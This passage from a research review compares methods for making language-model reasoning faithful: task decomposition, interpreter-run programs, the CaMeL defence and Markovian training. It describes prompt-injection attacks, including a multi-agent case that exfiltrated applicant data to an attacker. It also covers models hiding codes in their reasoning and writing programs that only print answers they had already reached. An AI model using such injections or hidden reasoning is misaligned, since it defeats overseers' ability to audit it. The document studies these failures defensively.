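The single-context variant doesn't fit the idea that decomposition makes reasoning more faithful. The suggestion lowered its accuracy more than it lowered that of chain of thought, and by more than the 16.6 points the model lost with worked examples and no reasoning. On HotpotQA, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 53.3%, close to what guessing would score on yes-or-no questions. Yet the corruption test suggests that its answers depended on the written text far more than chain-of-thought answers did. The suggestion may have biased the subanswers as the model wrote them, so that following the text more closely made the final answers more biased. Nobody has tested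 this explanation, but the result clearly shows that a model's answers can become more causally dependent on its written reasoning while a hidden influence on them also grows.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues still rate the single-context variant as more faithful than chain of thought overall, because they rescale the scores from the different tests and average them with equal weight. Someone who cares mainly about hidden influences could reasonably rank chain of thought higher.

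Isolation helped less clearly with other kinds of bias. When the researchers arranged the worked examples so that the right answer was always "A", accuracy changed by less than three points with all three methods. In another test, users described themselves and their views before asking about philosophy, politics or language research. An unbiased model would disagree with the user half the time. The model disagreed 14.7% of the time with factored decomposition and about 5% of the time with the other two methods. The researchers don't count this as a success, since the model had probably left the user's views out of its subquestions rather than resisted the bias.

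Factored decomposition gives weaker results on newer models. Luo and colleagues re-created it for Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models and tested it on 100 of their social-stereotype questions. Their measure of faithfulness, the correlation between effects and citations, rose from 0.78 to 0.83, from 0.73 to 0.78, and from 0.62 to 0.72 for the three models, but the uncertainty ranges were wide and overlapped. For Qwen3.5-27B, they counted 12 cases in which a piece of information influenced the answer much more than the explanation implied. Factored decomposition did not lower that number, while their own method of deleting uncited information halved it.

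### Subquestions that make no sense alone

Factored decomposition lowers accuracy because a subquestion can omit context needed to answer it. The 2023 prompt instructed the model to write each subquestion for someone else to answer without seeing the original problem. It should never write "the teacher" without explaining who that was, and should quote whole passages if necessary. In the answering stage, the prompt instructed the model to return "Unknown" if it lacked context. The model still wrote some subquestions that couldn't be answered in isolation, and sometimes it repeated one unchanged instead of rewording it.

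*AgentWeave* (2026), which describes a system for running AI agents efficiently, gives an example of a question that is hard to split. The question states that the film *We're No Angels* centred on three escaped convicts, names the actors who played two of them, and asks who played the third. A naive split separates the film's title from the request for the third actor, leaving one part with no question and the other with no way to identify the film. The system leaves a question whole if it can't establish that splitting is safe, and here it correctly answered Humphrey Bogart.

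Putting more of the original question into each subquestion restores its meaning but weakens the isolation. The same problem affects today's agents, which can delegate parts of a job to subagents with separate contexts. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026) points out that the main agent has to repeat relevant information to each subagent, which adds to the cost. Models also have little natural skill at dividing up work. In *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), GPT-5.4 and two openly available models, working on long documents, sometimes passed the exact original question to a subagent, which would have included any misleading hint in it.

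### A million separate steps

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took decomposition to an extreme by giving every step of a very long task its own context. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player must move a stack of different-sized disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 - 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Reasoning models of the time failed beyond about six disks when they wrote out the whole solution in one go.

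Each call to the model, GPT-4.1-mini, contained the puzzle's rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returned the next move and the new position, and a program copied both into the next prompt. Nothing else passed between calls. The researchers supplied the strategy, which was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that didn't involve it. This strategy fixes every move in advance, so the model never had to plan the solution or decide how to divide it up.

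An error rate of one in a thousand would still ruin a solution of this length. The program therefore sampled several answers to each step and accepted the first one to get k more votes than any other. Suppose that each sample is right with probability p, which has to be above one half, and that all the wrong samples agree with each other, which is the worst case. The probability of getting all s steps right is then

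P = (1 + ((1 - p)/p)^k)^(-s).

For p = 0.999 and s = 1,048,575, this gives about 35% with k = 2 and 99.9% with k = 3. Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3 and discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because those were more often wrong. The system completed every move without an error.

Three votes per step meant more than three million calls. The number of votes needed grows only with the logarithm of s, so the total cost is proportional to s ln s. If c is the cost of generating one step and each call handles m steps, Meyerson and colleagues estimate

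cost ≈ c s k / (p^(m-1) (2p - 1)).

The cost rises exponentially with m because the votes have to agree on a whole block of steps. At p = 0.999, blocks of 10,000 steps would cost more than 10,000 times as much as single steps. But blocks of ten would cost only about 1% more, if the model made no more errors per step in a longer answer. The formula is therefore a strong reason to avoid very large blocks but only a weak reason to use single steps, especially since it leaves out the cost of repeating the rules and the strategy in every prompt.

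Small steps also made a cheap model good enough. Of the proprietary models the researchers compared, o3-mini had the lowest error rate, but GPT-4.1-mini had by far the lowest expected cost.

This is a much stricter text bottleneck than the one in the 2023 study. The written position is the model's only source of information about where the disks are, so editing it should change the moves that follow. Meyerson and colleagues argue that limiting the information given to each call would also make AI systems easier to audit and control. That seems right for a task like this one, but we can't learn much about slanted subquestions from the experiment, because people did the decomposition. In a preliminary experiment, they had the model split up multiplication problems itself, with votes on each split. It solved all the five-digit problems and about 95% of the six-digit ones. A model has little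 reason to prefer one answer to a multiplication problem over another, so this tests how well it splits problems but not whether it splits them impartially.

### Steps that voting cannot fix

Voting only helps if the right answer is the most common one at every step. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) describes a puzzle where voting fails after fewer than 200 moves. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides on a one-dimensional board, which takes (n + 1)^2 - 1 moves. The researchers again supplied the strategy, gave each step its own context and used the same kind of voting. OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76% of runs at n = 11, 16% at n = 12 and none at n = 13.

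The model was nearly always right on most steps but wrong more than half the time on a few. Its typical mistake was to drop a checker when writing out a long row of the same colour. When the model makes a mistake consistently, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win, and the model can't detect the mistake on the next call because it is given only the faulty board. The hard steps also differed between models. With voting, GPT-5.2 failed every run at n = 15 but solved 96% at n = 16.

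Pushkin and Abbé's remedy gives some context back to the model. When the votes on a step disagree, the model predicts eight steps ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and the program takes a vote over what these predictions imply for the disputed step. With this change, o4-mini's success rate at n = 13 rose from 0% to 76%. Token use also rose, from about 1.5 million per solution to 7 million, or roughly 36,000 per move.

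### When isolation improves accuracy

Most recent work on splitting up tasks aims at accuracy, but it helps explain why isolating subquestions hurt performance in 2023. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) uses a simple mathematical model in which a single agent gets worse as its context fills up, while a team loses performance whenever one agent hands work to another. The team outperforms the single agent on long enough tasks if the total loss from a growing context is larger than the loss from a handoff, and never does otherwise.

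Experimental results are broadly consistent with this. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared single-agent and multi-agent systems on questions that combine several facts, with the same limit on thinking for both. Single agents did better, except when the researchers had corrupted much of the context. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) tested a phone-operating agent with separate modules for planning, deciding and acting. Merging the modules lowered its success rate by 26.1 points on long tasks, but did not significantly lower it on short tasks that needed only one screen.

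*When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) includes a control in which one agent receives the same list of subtasks as the team but works through them in a shared context, much like the single-context variant from 2023. The comparison indicated that the team's advantage came from the separate contexts, not the list. Deleting necessary information from the handoffs lowered performance for every model. The 2023 questions were only a sentence or two long, so a fresh context could do little to reduce confusion, but a badly worded subquestion could still make the model miss the answer.

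## Plans written as programs and run by an interpreter

In factored decomposition, a model still has the question in its context when it picks the final answer, so it can ignore the subanswers. Another design leaves that last step to an interpreter, which is ordinary software that carries out a program's instructions one by one. The model writes the program, and the interpreter runs it and returns the answer. The interpreter never receives the question, so it computes the answer from the program alone.

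### Translating, then solving

In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) proposed this design because ordinary written reasoning sometimes doesn't lead to the answer that follows it. In one of their examples, a model is asked how many Lego sets a boy has left after selling some to buy video games. Its reasoning only adds up amounts of money and ends at $200. The model then answers that he has 0 sets left, a number that appears nowhere in the reasoning.

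Their method has two stages. In the translation stage, the model reads the question and writes a program, with comments that split the question into subquestions and quote the supporting text. In the solving stage, software runs the program. For the pencil sum, the model would write something like this in the programming language Python:

```
# 1. How many pencils are there at first? (support: "3 boxes of 12 pencils")
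pencils_start = 3 * 12
# 2. How many does the shop give away? (support: "gives away 10 pencils")
pencils_given = 10
# 3. How many are left? (depends on 1 and 2)
pencils_left = pencils_start - pencils_given
```

The interpreter returns 26. If someone replaces "3 * 12" with 38, it returns 28, every time.

The language and the software depend on the task. To answer "Would an apple sink in water?", the model uses a logic language to write the densities of an apple (0.75) and water (1), and the rule that the answer is yes only if the apple is denser. For a household robot, the model writes only the goal, such as having the coke in the trash and a sponge with the user, and a planning program finds the actions. At about the same time, two other groups developed program-aided language models and program of thoughts, in which models write Python programs. According to Lyu and colleagues, those groups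 aimed for accuracy, while their own goal was reasoning that people could trust as an explanation.

The method also improved accuracy. With Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, it beat chain of thought on nine of ten datasets. Accuracy rose from 63.3% to 72.3% on grade-school mathematics and from 59.9% to 81.6% on questions about dates. These gains depended on the interpreter. When the researchers had Codex, rather than the interpreter, work out the answer from the program, accuracy fell by 50.8 points on the mathematics and 22.9 points on the dates.

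### What the interpreter guarantees

Write exec(r) for the output of the interpreter when it runs the program r. The whole system then computes

p(r, a | q) = p(r | q) × 1[a = exec(r)],

where the last factor is 1 if a is the program's output and 0 otherwise. In other words, the output is a function of the program. This closes the direct path completely, because neither the question nor the model's hidden states reach the interpreter. The program is always sufficient for the answer, and any edit that changes what the program computes changes the answer.

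The guarantee doesn't cover the comments, because the interpreter skips them. If the comment "gives away 10 pencils" appeared above a line that sets the number to 4, the program would use 4 and output 32. Lyu and colleagues included comments partly so that people who can't program could follow the reasoning, but the comments those people would rely on have no effect on the answer.

The guarantee also holds for wrong programs, which determine their outputs as strictly as correct ones do. *Logic-LM* (2023), which applies the same design to logic puzzles, describes the reasoning as faithful as long as the model has formulated the problem correctly. That condition affects whether the output answers the question, but causal dependence does not require it. A correct answer does not prove that the program is correct. On StrategyQA, whose questions need unstated background knowledge, human raters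 judged only 66.7% of the programs behind correct answers to be fully correct, although some of their objections were mistaken. One program reached the right answer to a question about Karachi and Alexander the Great using the false statement that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India.

### When the model applies the rule itself

Many applications stop short of a program. They have a model fill in a form, such as a grading rubric, and then give a verdict that should follow from it. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, tested whether the verdict really does follow. They chose four tasks in which a fixed rule turns the form into the verdict, so that every edit has exactly one correct result:

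- Chemistry grading (1,233 cases): the model marks rubric items true or false, and the grade is the number marked true.
- Fact-checking (178 cases): the model answers yes-or-no questions about a claim, and the answers determine whether the claim is supported or refuted.
- Table checking (1,252 cases): the model writes a formal query that tests a statement against a table, and the verdict is the query's result.
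- Code tracing (788 cases): the model lists the value of each variable as a short function runs, and the last values determine the output.

They tested twelve openly available models from the Qwen, Llama, Falcon and Gemma families, with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. Each model first produced a form and a verdict. The researchers corrected the form if it was wrong, and otherwise made a counterfactual change that implied a different verdict. They then put the edited form at the start of the model's reply, kept the original input in its context, and had the model write only the verdict.

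In one chemistry case, Qwen-3 8B marked seven items true and gave a grade of 7. When the researchers changed one item to false, the model correctly lowered the grade to 6. A code example shows how a model might fail. A function adds 1 to its input, stores the result as y, and returns y doubled. For an input of 3, y is 4 and the output is 8. If someone changes y to 7 in the trace, a model that follows the trace answers 14, but one that goes back to the function still answers 8.

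The table gives the percentage of cases in which the verdict followed from the form, averaged over the twelve models.

| Task | Model's own form | Edited form | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | 63 | 58 | 46 |
| Fact-checking | 70 | 55 | 46 |
| Table checking | 29 | 48 | 22 |
| Code tracing | 46 | 30 | 23 |

On three tasks, about 18 to 24% of verdicts matched the model's own form but not the edited version. These verdicts would look faithful to anyone who read only the output. The figure for table checking is 7%, but verdicts there seldom matched the models' own queries.

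Larger models were better at following the chemistry rubric, which they needed to add up the grade. They were worse at following the trace on code, where they could find the answer without it. The 235-billion-parameter model's answer matched its own trace in 74% of cases and the edited trace in 17%.

Models followed counterfactual changes more often than corrections, most clearly in chemistry and table checking. An overseer would want the opposite, since they would usually intervene to fix a mistake. Part of the difference may come from the choice of cases, because only forms that the model had got wrong needed correcting, and those were presumably harder.

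Stronger instructions had mixed effects. One prompt warned that someone might have altered the form and told the model to trust it over the input, and another told the model to treat the form as the ultimate truth. With the second prompt, the share of chemistry cases in which Qwen-3 8B passed both checks rose from 52% to 63%, but its share in fact-checking fell from 31% to 21%. Llama-3.1 8B's share in chemistry fell from 27% to 17%. Somov and colleagues conclude that instructions help little. That is fair for code and tables, but some larger models improved in fact-checking, such as Qwen-3 32B, which rose from 50% to 76%.

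They also fine-tuned two models on pairs of responses, rewarding the response that followed the edited form over the one that ignored it. Qwen-3 8B's score rose from 52% to 73% in chemistry and from 30% to 37% on code. In fact-checking, its accuracy rose from 63% to 92%, but its verdicts did not depend more on the checklist, since it passed both checks slightly less often than before (29% against 31%).

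Having a software tool apply the rule, instead of the model, worked much better. The model copied its form into a request to the tool, which returned the verdict. For most pairings of model and task, the share of verdicts that matched the original form but not the edited one fell below 3%. The main exceptions were two small models that had trouble copying the chemistry rubric, whose shares were 26% and 18%.

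Somov and colleagues attribute much of the original failure to models' difficulty in applying the rules. On code, however, they think the capable models were bypassing the trace, because these models had ignored edits most often and improved most with the tool. Both explanations are plausible, but the tool also makes the test easier, because the model only has to copy the form. The tool computes the verdict from what the model sends, so a model could still change the form before sending it. A pipeline that passed the form straight to the tool would prevent this.

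An answer that follows the checklist exactly also repeats its mistakes. In fact-checking, the eleven models with complete results averaged 82% accuracy without a checklist, 61% with one, and 52% when the tool computed the verdict. Badly formed requests may account for some of the drop from 61% to 52%, but most of the total loss came with the introduction of the checklist.

### Programs that only print an answer

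Using an interpreter doesn't guarantee anything about how the model chose the program. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their translation stage remains opaque. In the apple example, a model that already leaned towards "yes" could write 1.1 for the apple's density, and the interpreter would return "yes". In the extreme case, the model could solve the pencil sum without writing any steps and make the whole program "print(26)". The output would still depend on the program, but the program wouldn't show how the model got 26.

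Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, measured how often reasoning models solve problems in their reasoning before writing the program. They gave three openly available models scheduling problems, logic puzzles and block-stacking problems, and told them to let the program find the solution. Another language model then labelled 2,000 pieces of reasoning and the programs that followed. In 85% of cases the tested model did at least some of the solving in its reasoning, and in 77% the reasoning contained a complete answer.

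Most programs nevertheless searched for the answer from scratch. Of the 1,791 that ran, 163 (9%) used the earlier answer in some way: 47 printed it, 88 hard-coded some of its decisions, and 28 searched in an order that led back to it. GPT-OSS-120B wrote 40 of the 47 programs that printed the answer, all for the task of planning a day of meetings in Python.

Checking whether outputs are correct can't reveal which programs only print an answer copied from the earlier reasoning. All 26 that copied a correct answer passed, and all 19 that copied a wrong one failed. Of the 84 programs that did their own search when the earlier answer was wrong, 32% were right, but 37 (44%) reached the same wrong answer as the reasoning. The model may have misread the problem and then repeated the mistake in the code, which an interpreter can't fix.

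Warning the models not to solve problems in advance reduced this behavior by only about a quarter. GPT-OSS-120B almost stopped printing answers to the meeting problems, but it still wrote some decisions into its programs. Hiding the numbers worked better. Amonkar and colleagues replaced each value in the scheduling problems with a placeholder and supplied the real values only when the program ran. In the pencil sum, the model would read about N1 boxes of N2 pencils and a gift of N3, so it could write "N1 * N2 - N3" but not the answer, 26.

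Placeholders cut the amount of text used for solving by 97%, with no loss of accuracy. One of the two models tested wrote 54% more reasoning per problem, apparently because it raised concerns about values it wasn't given. The method also requires problems whose values separate cleanly from their structure, so it was used only on the two scheduling tasks.

### CaMeL: writing the program before reading the data

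CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, also hides data from the model that writes the program, but its purpose is to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or web page that an agent will read. An ordinary agent reads the result of each action before choosing the next, so any planted instructions in that result are in its context when it chooses.

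Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how CaMeL separates these steps:

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It sees no emails, web pages or other untrusted data.
2. A custom interpreter runs the program, calls the tools, and stores their results as variables.
3. When the program needs to extract something from a text, it calls a "quarantined" model, which can read untrusted data but can't use tools.
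4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks these records against security policies and blocks calls that break them.

In the CaMeL paper's example, the program reads the messages in a chat channel, has the quarantined model extract Bob's email address, and sends "Meeting at 3pm" to that address. A planted message can't add a step that deletes files, because the program is already fixed. It could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, so CaMeL also needs the policies.

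Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call the main guarantee control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can affect which of the program's existing branches the interpreter takes, but it can't add new ones. Every tool call therefore comes from the written plan, which an overseer can check before anything happens. Nikolaou and colleagues built a system that does this automatically, for example by rejecting any plan that could disconnect a computer from the network without approval. But the plan doesn't show why the privileged model chose those steps, and the quarantined model can be as unfaithful as any other.

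Reports of CaMeL's effect on ordinary performance differ widely. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the loss in performance as comparatively modest on AgentDojo, a benchmark that exposes agents to planted instructions while they use tools for tasks such as sending messages and making reservations. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) likewise reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks while maintaining comparable task performance. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reran CaMeL on the benchmark and found that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (30%). SecureClaw's defence, which still lets the agent choose its actions one at a time, completed 59 and let four attacks through. The rerun used an adapted version of CaMeL, so its completion rate may understate what the original can do.

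The guarantee depends on the model that writes the program never seeing untrusted data. One way this can fail is when a program crashes and CaMeL has the model write another. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that this happens outside the interpreter's checks, even though the new program can depend on error messages from the failed run.

The other failure occurs when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. An attacker had put an instruction in the applicant database to send the data to an outside email address as well. The first agent's program pasted the summary, including the instruction, into its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the request as coming from its user and wrote a program that emailed the data to the attacker. The researchers' remedy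 sends data and instructions between agents through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 0.0% of the time with this remedy, 0.2% with separately protected agents, and 12.9% without CaMeL.

### Tasks that don't fit

Lyu and colleagues' method did worse than chain of thought on only one dataset, StrategyQA, where it scored 63.0% against 72.5%. Codex with no reasoning scored 63.9%, slightly better than the method. Syntax errors made up 29% of the failures that Lyu and colleagues examined, probably because Codex had seen little of the logic language in training. Newer models write code far better, so syntax errors presumably reduce accuracy less now.

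Missing background knowledge is harder to fix. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) describes a puzzle about whether Harry gains knowledge, where the solver returns "uncertain" because the translation omits the facts that Harry is a person and *Walden* is a book. A human reader would fill in both without noticing. The model can add such facts to the program, but then it has to decide what they are. For the earlier question of which applicant to hire as a nurse, a program could add up scores for experience and compassion, but the model would choose the scores and their weights, so any bias would move into those numbers.

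For agents, the main drawback is having to commit to a program before the facts are known. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*, argue that this is rarely a problem on the web. They judged that every task in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, could be done with a program written in advance, and that 81% would need no language model while the program runs. These results come from analyzing the tasks rather than testing a working agent, and they depend on each website offering a complete set of reliable, documented commands, which few do. Without such commands, the program has to consist of clicks, and a click at the same place on the screen might open a product page or buy the product. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) notes that earlier systems of this kind worked only with a few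 well-defined tools.

Security policies also reduce how many tasks an agent completes, because useful plans often have to act on untrusted data. *SPA* (2026) tested an agent that plans first, with and without checks on where data may go. The checks lowered its success rate on ordinary tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%. They stopped about 53% of runs, typically because the plan passed the output of an untrusted tool to a more sensitive one.

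Some requests can't become a fixed program. If a user asks an agent to carry out the steps in a colleague's email, the steps are in data that the privileged model must not read. Letting it read the email would make the task possible, but would also let anyone who can alter the email rewrite the plan.

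## Markovian training: answering from the reasoning text alone

An interpreter completely closes the direct path from question to answer, but only for tasks that can be written as programs. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps the reasoning in ordinary language. A language model reads the question and writes its reasoning, then software removes the question and the model has to predict the answer from the reasoning alone. Models don't naturally write reasoning that is sufficient without the question, so most of the method consists of training them to do it.

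For the pencil problem, the reasoning "3 x 12 = 36. 36 - 10 = 26" lets the model answer without seeing the question. If the reasoning is only "Multiply the boxes by the pencils in each box, then subtract the ones given away", the model can't work out the answer because the text omits the numbers. Untrained models often write instructions like these. When Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model from Meta, had to add fifteen numbers, it recommended adding them one at a time, perhaps starting with the smallest, and hit its length limit before adding any. After training, it wrote running totals, starting with "1 + 47 = 48. 48 + 35 = 83", and reached the correct sum of 761.

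### What the answer stage can read

A process is Markovian if its future depends on its past only through its current state. An earlier version of the paper, *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (2025), defines a Markovian language model by two functions. An update function takes the newest input and the current state and produces a new state, which is a piece of text. A predictor then predicts the next input from that state alone. For a single question, the first state is a fixed instruction to work step by step, the new state is the reasoning r, and the next input is the answer a. The question can therefore affect the answer only through r. The same network can serve as both functions. As the predictor, it processes the reasoning from scratch, without the hidden states it computed when the question was in view. Masking the question would not remove those hidden states.

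Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi (2026), in *Reasoning as Compression*, start from the same problem and go the other way. Their name for the conflict between the direct path and the Markov condition is the "Attention–Markov Incompatibility". Their method leaves the question in view and trains the reasoning to add only what the question lacks, by maximising

I(r; a | q) - β I(q; r).

The first term is the information that the reasoning adds about the answer, given the question. The second is the information that the reasoning shares with the question, and β sets how heavily to penalise it. In practice, the model is rewarded for a correct answer and penalised for each token, with a larger penalty for tokens to which another language model assigns low probability. On one 1.5-billion-parameter model, this shortened the reasoning by about 24% and raised average accuracy by 1.5 points. But reasoning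 that stands alone has to repeat the relevant parts of the question, and this objective penalises that repetition. Developers who train a model to reason briefly while it has access to the question may therefore make the reasoning less sufficient on its own.

### The reward and the training method

Viteri and colleagues reward the model for reasoning that makes the correct answer easy to predict:

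R = ln p(a | r) - ln p'(a | r').

The model in training writes the reasoning r. A frozen copy of the original model writes the baseline reasoning r' for the same question and also supplies p'. If the right answer has a probability of 0.5 given r and 0.05 given r', the reward is ln 10, or about 2.3, and nobody grades the individual reasoning steps. An easy answer gets a high probability after almost any text, so subtracting the baseline rewards the model only for improving on where it started.

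For each question, the model samples several pieces of reasoning in parallel, and the training program rescales their rewards to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0 become roughly 1.4, 0, 0 and -1.4. The update makes the first piece of reasoning more likely and the last one less likely. This is a version of GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method for reasoning models.

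In standard GRPO the reward is a fixed number, such as 1 for a correct answer. Here the reward itself depends on the model's weights, because the same model reads the reasoning and predicts the answer. The expected reward for a question is the sum over possible texts of p(r | q) R, and the product rule gives its gradient as

E[ R ∇ ln p(r | q) + ∇ ln p(a | r) ].

The first term teaches the model to write better reasoning, and the second teaches it to get the answer from that reasoning. The baseline contributes nothing to the second term because it is frozen. In the 2025 version, a frozen copy also predicted the answers from the trained reasoning, so only the writing improved. The conference version trains both the writing and the answer prediction, and weights the two terms equally.

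Training both the writer and the reader makes a private code easier to develop, because they can change together. The KL penalty works against this by lowering the reward for text the original model would be unlikely to write. In the 2025 training runs on mathematics, the penalty was 0.1 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the trained model's choice of text and the original model's. A code made of ordinary phrases, like the earlier example in which "let us count carefully" stood for 36, would lower the reward much less than strange text would. Viteri and colleagues argue only that the penalty and the natural tendencies of training discourage hidden codes in practice.

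The 2025 version also capped the length of the reasoning, at 150 tokens for mathematics problems and 50 tokens for a task in which the model read the first 200 tokens of a Wikipedia article and predicted the next 100. The argument for the method requires the reasoning to be shorter than the text it predicts, since the model could otherwise write its prediction straight into the reasoning. Only the Wikipedia task meets this condition, as a mathematics answer such as 26 fits easily into 150 tokens. For the other tasks, Viteri and colleagues rely on the observation that their models did not learn to write bare answers, because these small models could seldom find the answers without steps. A model that can solve the problems without steps could still learn to write only the answer.

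### Accuracy with and without the question

The main comparison is with a matched model trained similarly but with the question still available. Both started from Llama 3.1 8B. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and the last column is in percentage points.

| Task | Untrained | Question deleted | Question kept | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 19.6 | 57.1 | 63.3 | -6.2 |
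| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.1 | 79.9 | 78.6 | +1.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 21.4 | 55.5 | 68.7 | -13.2 |
| SVAMP (simple arithmetic stories) | 18.0 | 42.3 | 43.3 | -1.0 |
| Adding fifteen numbers | 1.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 | +1.0 |

Viteri and colleagues summarise this as an average loss of three to four points. The average is 3.6, but it would be only 1.2 without MMLU, where the loss was 13 points. The uncertainty ranges are about 2.5 points either way on MMLU and GSM8K, so chance in the choice of test questions is unlikely to explain the losses on those two benchmarks, though it could explain the other three differences. These ranges do not cover variation between training runs. Three runs of the 2025 version finished at 58.2%, 62.9% and 69.1% on GSM8K, a spread wider than the 6-point loss in the table.

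The loss on MMLU may occur because some questions include long passages or four detailed options, which a short text can't hold in full. ARC-Challenge is also multiple-choice, but its questions are shorter and the model lost nothing there. The training recipe may also explain part of the loss. A variant that apparently leaves out a normalisation step scored 62.8% on MMLU, about 6 points below the model that kept the question. Another variant, "NoReward", presumably drops the gradient through the reward. It did better than the main version on GSM8K (62.2%) but worse on MMLU (46.6%) and addition (81.0%), so no recipe was best on every task.

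The untrained scores seem to measure how well an untrained model performs in this unusual pipeline, in which a length cap cuts its reasoning short and the question is then removed. The near-tripling of Llama's score on grade-school mathematics therefore doesn't show that training nearly tripled its mathematical ability. The untrained score on MMLU, 21.4%, is below the 25% that guessing would score with four options. On one problem about the weights of two frogs, the baseline reasoning ended at "10x = 120", before solving for x.

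The same models do far better in ordinary use. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has not been trained to follow instructions, scored 78.2% on GSM8K and 73.0% on MMLU. The prompts differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that training mostly recovers ability that the pipeline had suppressed, and recovers only part of it. The matched model that could still see the question also scored well below 78.2%, so deleting the question probably accounts for less of the shortfall than the rest of the set-up does.

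Some results are hard to explain by reasoning ability. SVAMP is easier than GSM8K, yet both trained Llama models did much worse on it. Qwen3 4B, a smaller model, rose from 13.0% to 71.6% on GSM8K and from 39.8% to 85.0% on ARC-Challenge. But it rose only from 28.3% to 31.7% on SVAMP and from 0% to 0.5% on adding fifteen numbers, a task on which Llama reached 98%. Problems with format or unstable training seem a more likely cause than a real inability to add. One variant of the training collapsed on GSM8K and SVAMP, scoring zero on both.

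Results on Wikipedia text are also mixed. In the 2025 version, training raised the share of next tokens the model predicted correctly from 8.2% to 10.5%. Llama normally gets 16.9% of tokens at that position right without seeing the article's opening, so the reasoning text was worse than no text. Viteri and colleagues attribute this to the unusual prompt format. In the conference version, the model that lost the opening passage predicted the continuation better than the matched model, which kept it. A model with more information should be able to do at least as well, so the matched model's training presumably fell short of what it could have achieved. This is a reason for caution about the small losses in the table as well.

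### Damaging the reasoning

To test how much answers depended on the reasoning, Viteri and colleagues deleted characters from it, replaced characters at random, or cut off its beginning or end, and measured how far the log-probability of the right answer fell. Across kinds and amounts of damage, it generally fell further for the models trained to answer without the question. This is expected, since a model that still has the question can use it to repair or replace damaged reasoning.

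The exception was adding fifteen numbers, where the model without the question was more robust than the matched one by the researchers' measure, for both Llama and Mistral 7B. This is probably because neither version of such a small model can add fifteen numbers without writing the running totals, so both depend on the text whether or not they can see the question. Each running total also appears twice, as the result of one step and at the start of the next, so a reader can often recover a damaged digit.

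The damage tests in the 2025 version are weaker evidence than they look. They compared the trained reasoning r with the baseline reasoning r'. Writing d for the damage and using a frozen predictor throughout, the measure was

[ln p(a | r) - ln p(a | d(r))] - [ln p(a | r') - ln p(a | d(r'))].

If the damage is total, d(r) and d(r') are equally uninformative and their terms cancel, leaving ln p(a | r) - ln p(a | r'), which is the training reward. Any model that trained successfully would therefore become more "fragile" under total damage. Light damage is more informative. On addition problems, cutting off the last 10% of Mistral's reasoning began to hurt fairly early in training, presumably because the final total is at the end.

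The 2025 version also states that changing the reasoning necessarily changes the answer, which is too strong. If someone changes the first step of the pencil reasoning to "3 x 12 = 38" but leaves "36 - 10 = 26" in place, the predictor can still copy 26 from the end, leaving the answer unchanged. Deleting the question ensures that the answer depends only on the text and what the model already knows, but not that it depends on every step.

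Mistakes carry through when later steps build on them. In one example, the trained Mistral model wrote "609 + 95 = 694", which is 10 too low, and carried the error through to a final total of 814 instead of 824. An overseer reading that text could find the faulty line and expect that correcting it would change the answer, as long as the later totals changed too.

### Can other models read it?

If training had produced a private code, other models should have trouble using Llama's reasoning. Viteri and colleagues gave that reasoning to Mistral, Microsoft's Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, and measured the probability each assigned to the correct answer. The probabilities rose together as Llama's training progressed, on both GSM8K and Wikipedia text. The GPT-2 result is the most informative, because a model that weak is unlikely to decode a sophisticated hidden message.

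This is good evidence that a reader doesn't need to know a code to get the answer from the text. It is weaker evidence about the steps, because as training on GSM8K went on, more of Llama's texts contained the correct answer word for word, and GPT-2 could do better simply by copying it. A readable text can also carry extra information that only the original model would detect. A more direct test would be to ask people to predict the answer from the reasoning. Viteri and colleagues suggest this, and even suggest including people's success in the reward, but they judged a large study too expensive.

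They aim for the reasoning to be sufficient for the answer, and do not claim that it mirrors the computation inside the model. The model might have computed the answer before writing steps that lead to it, and the reward would be just as high.

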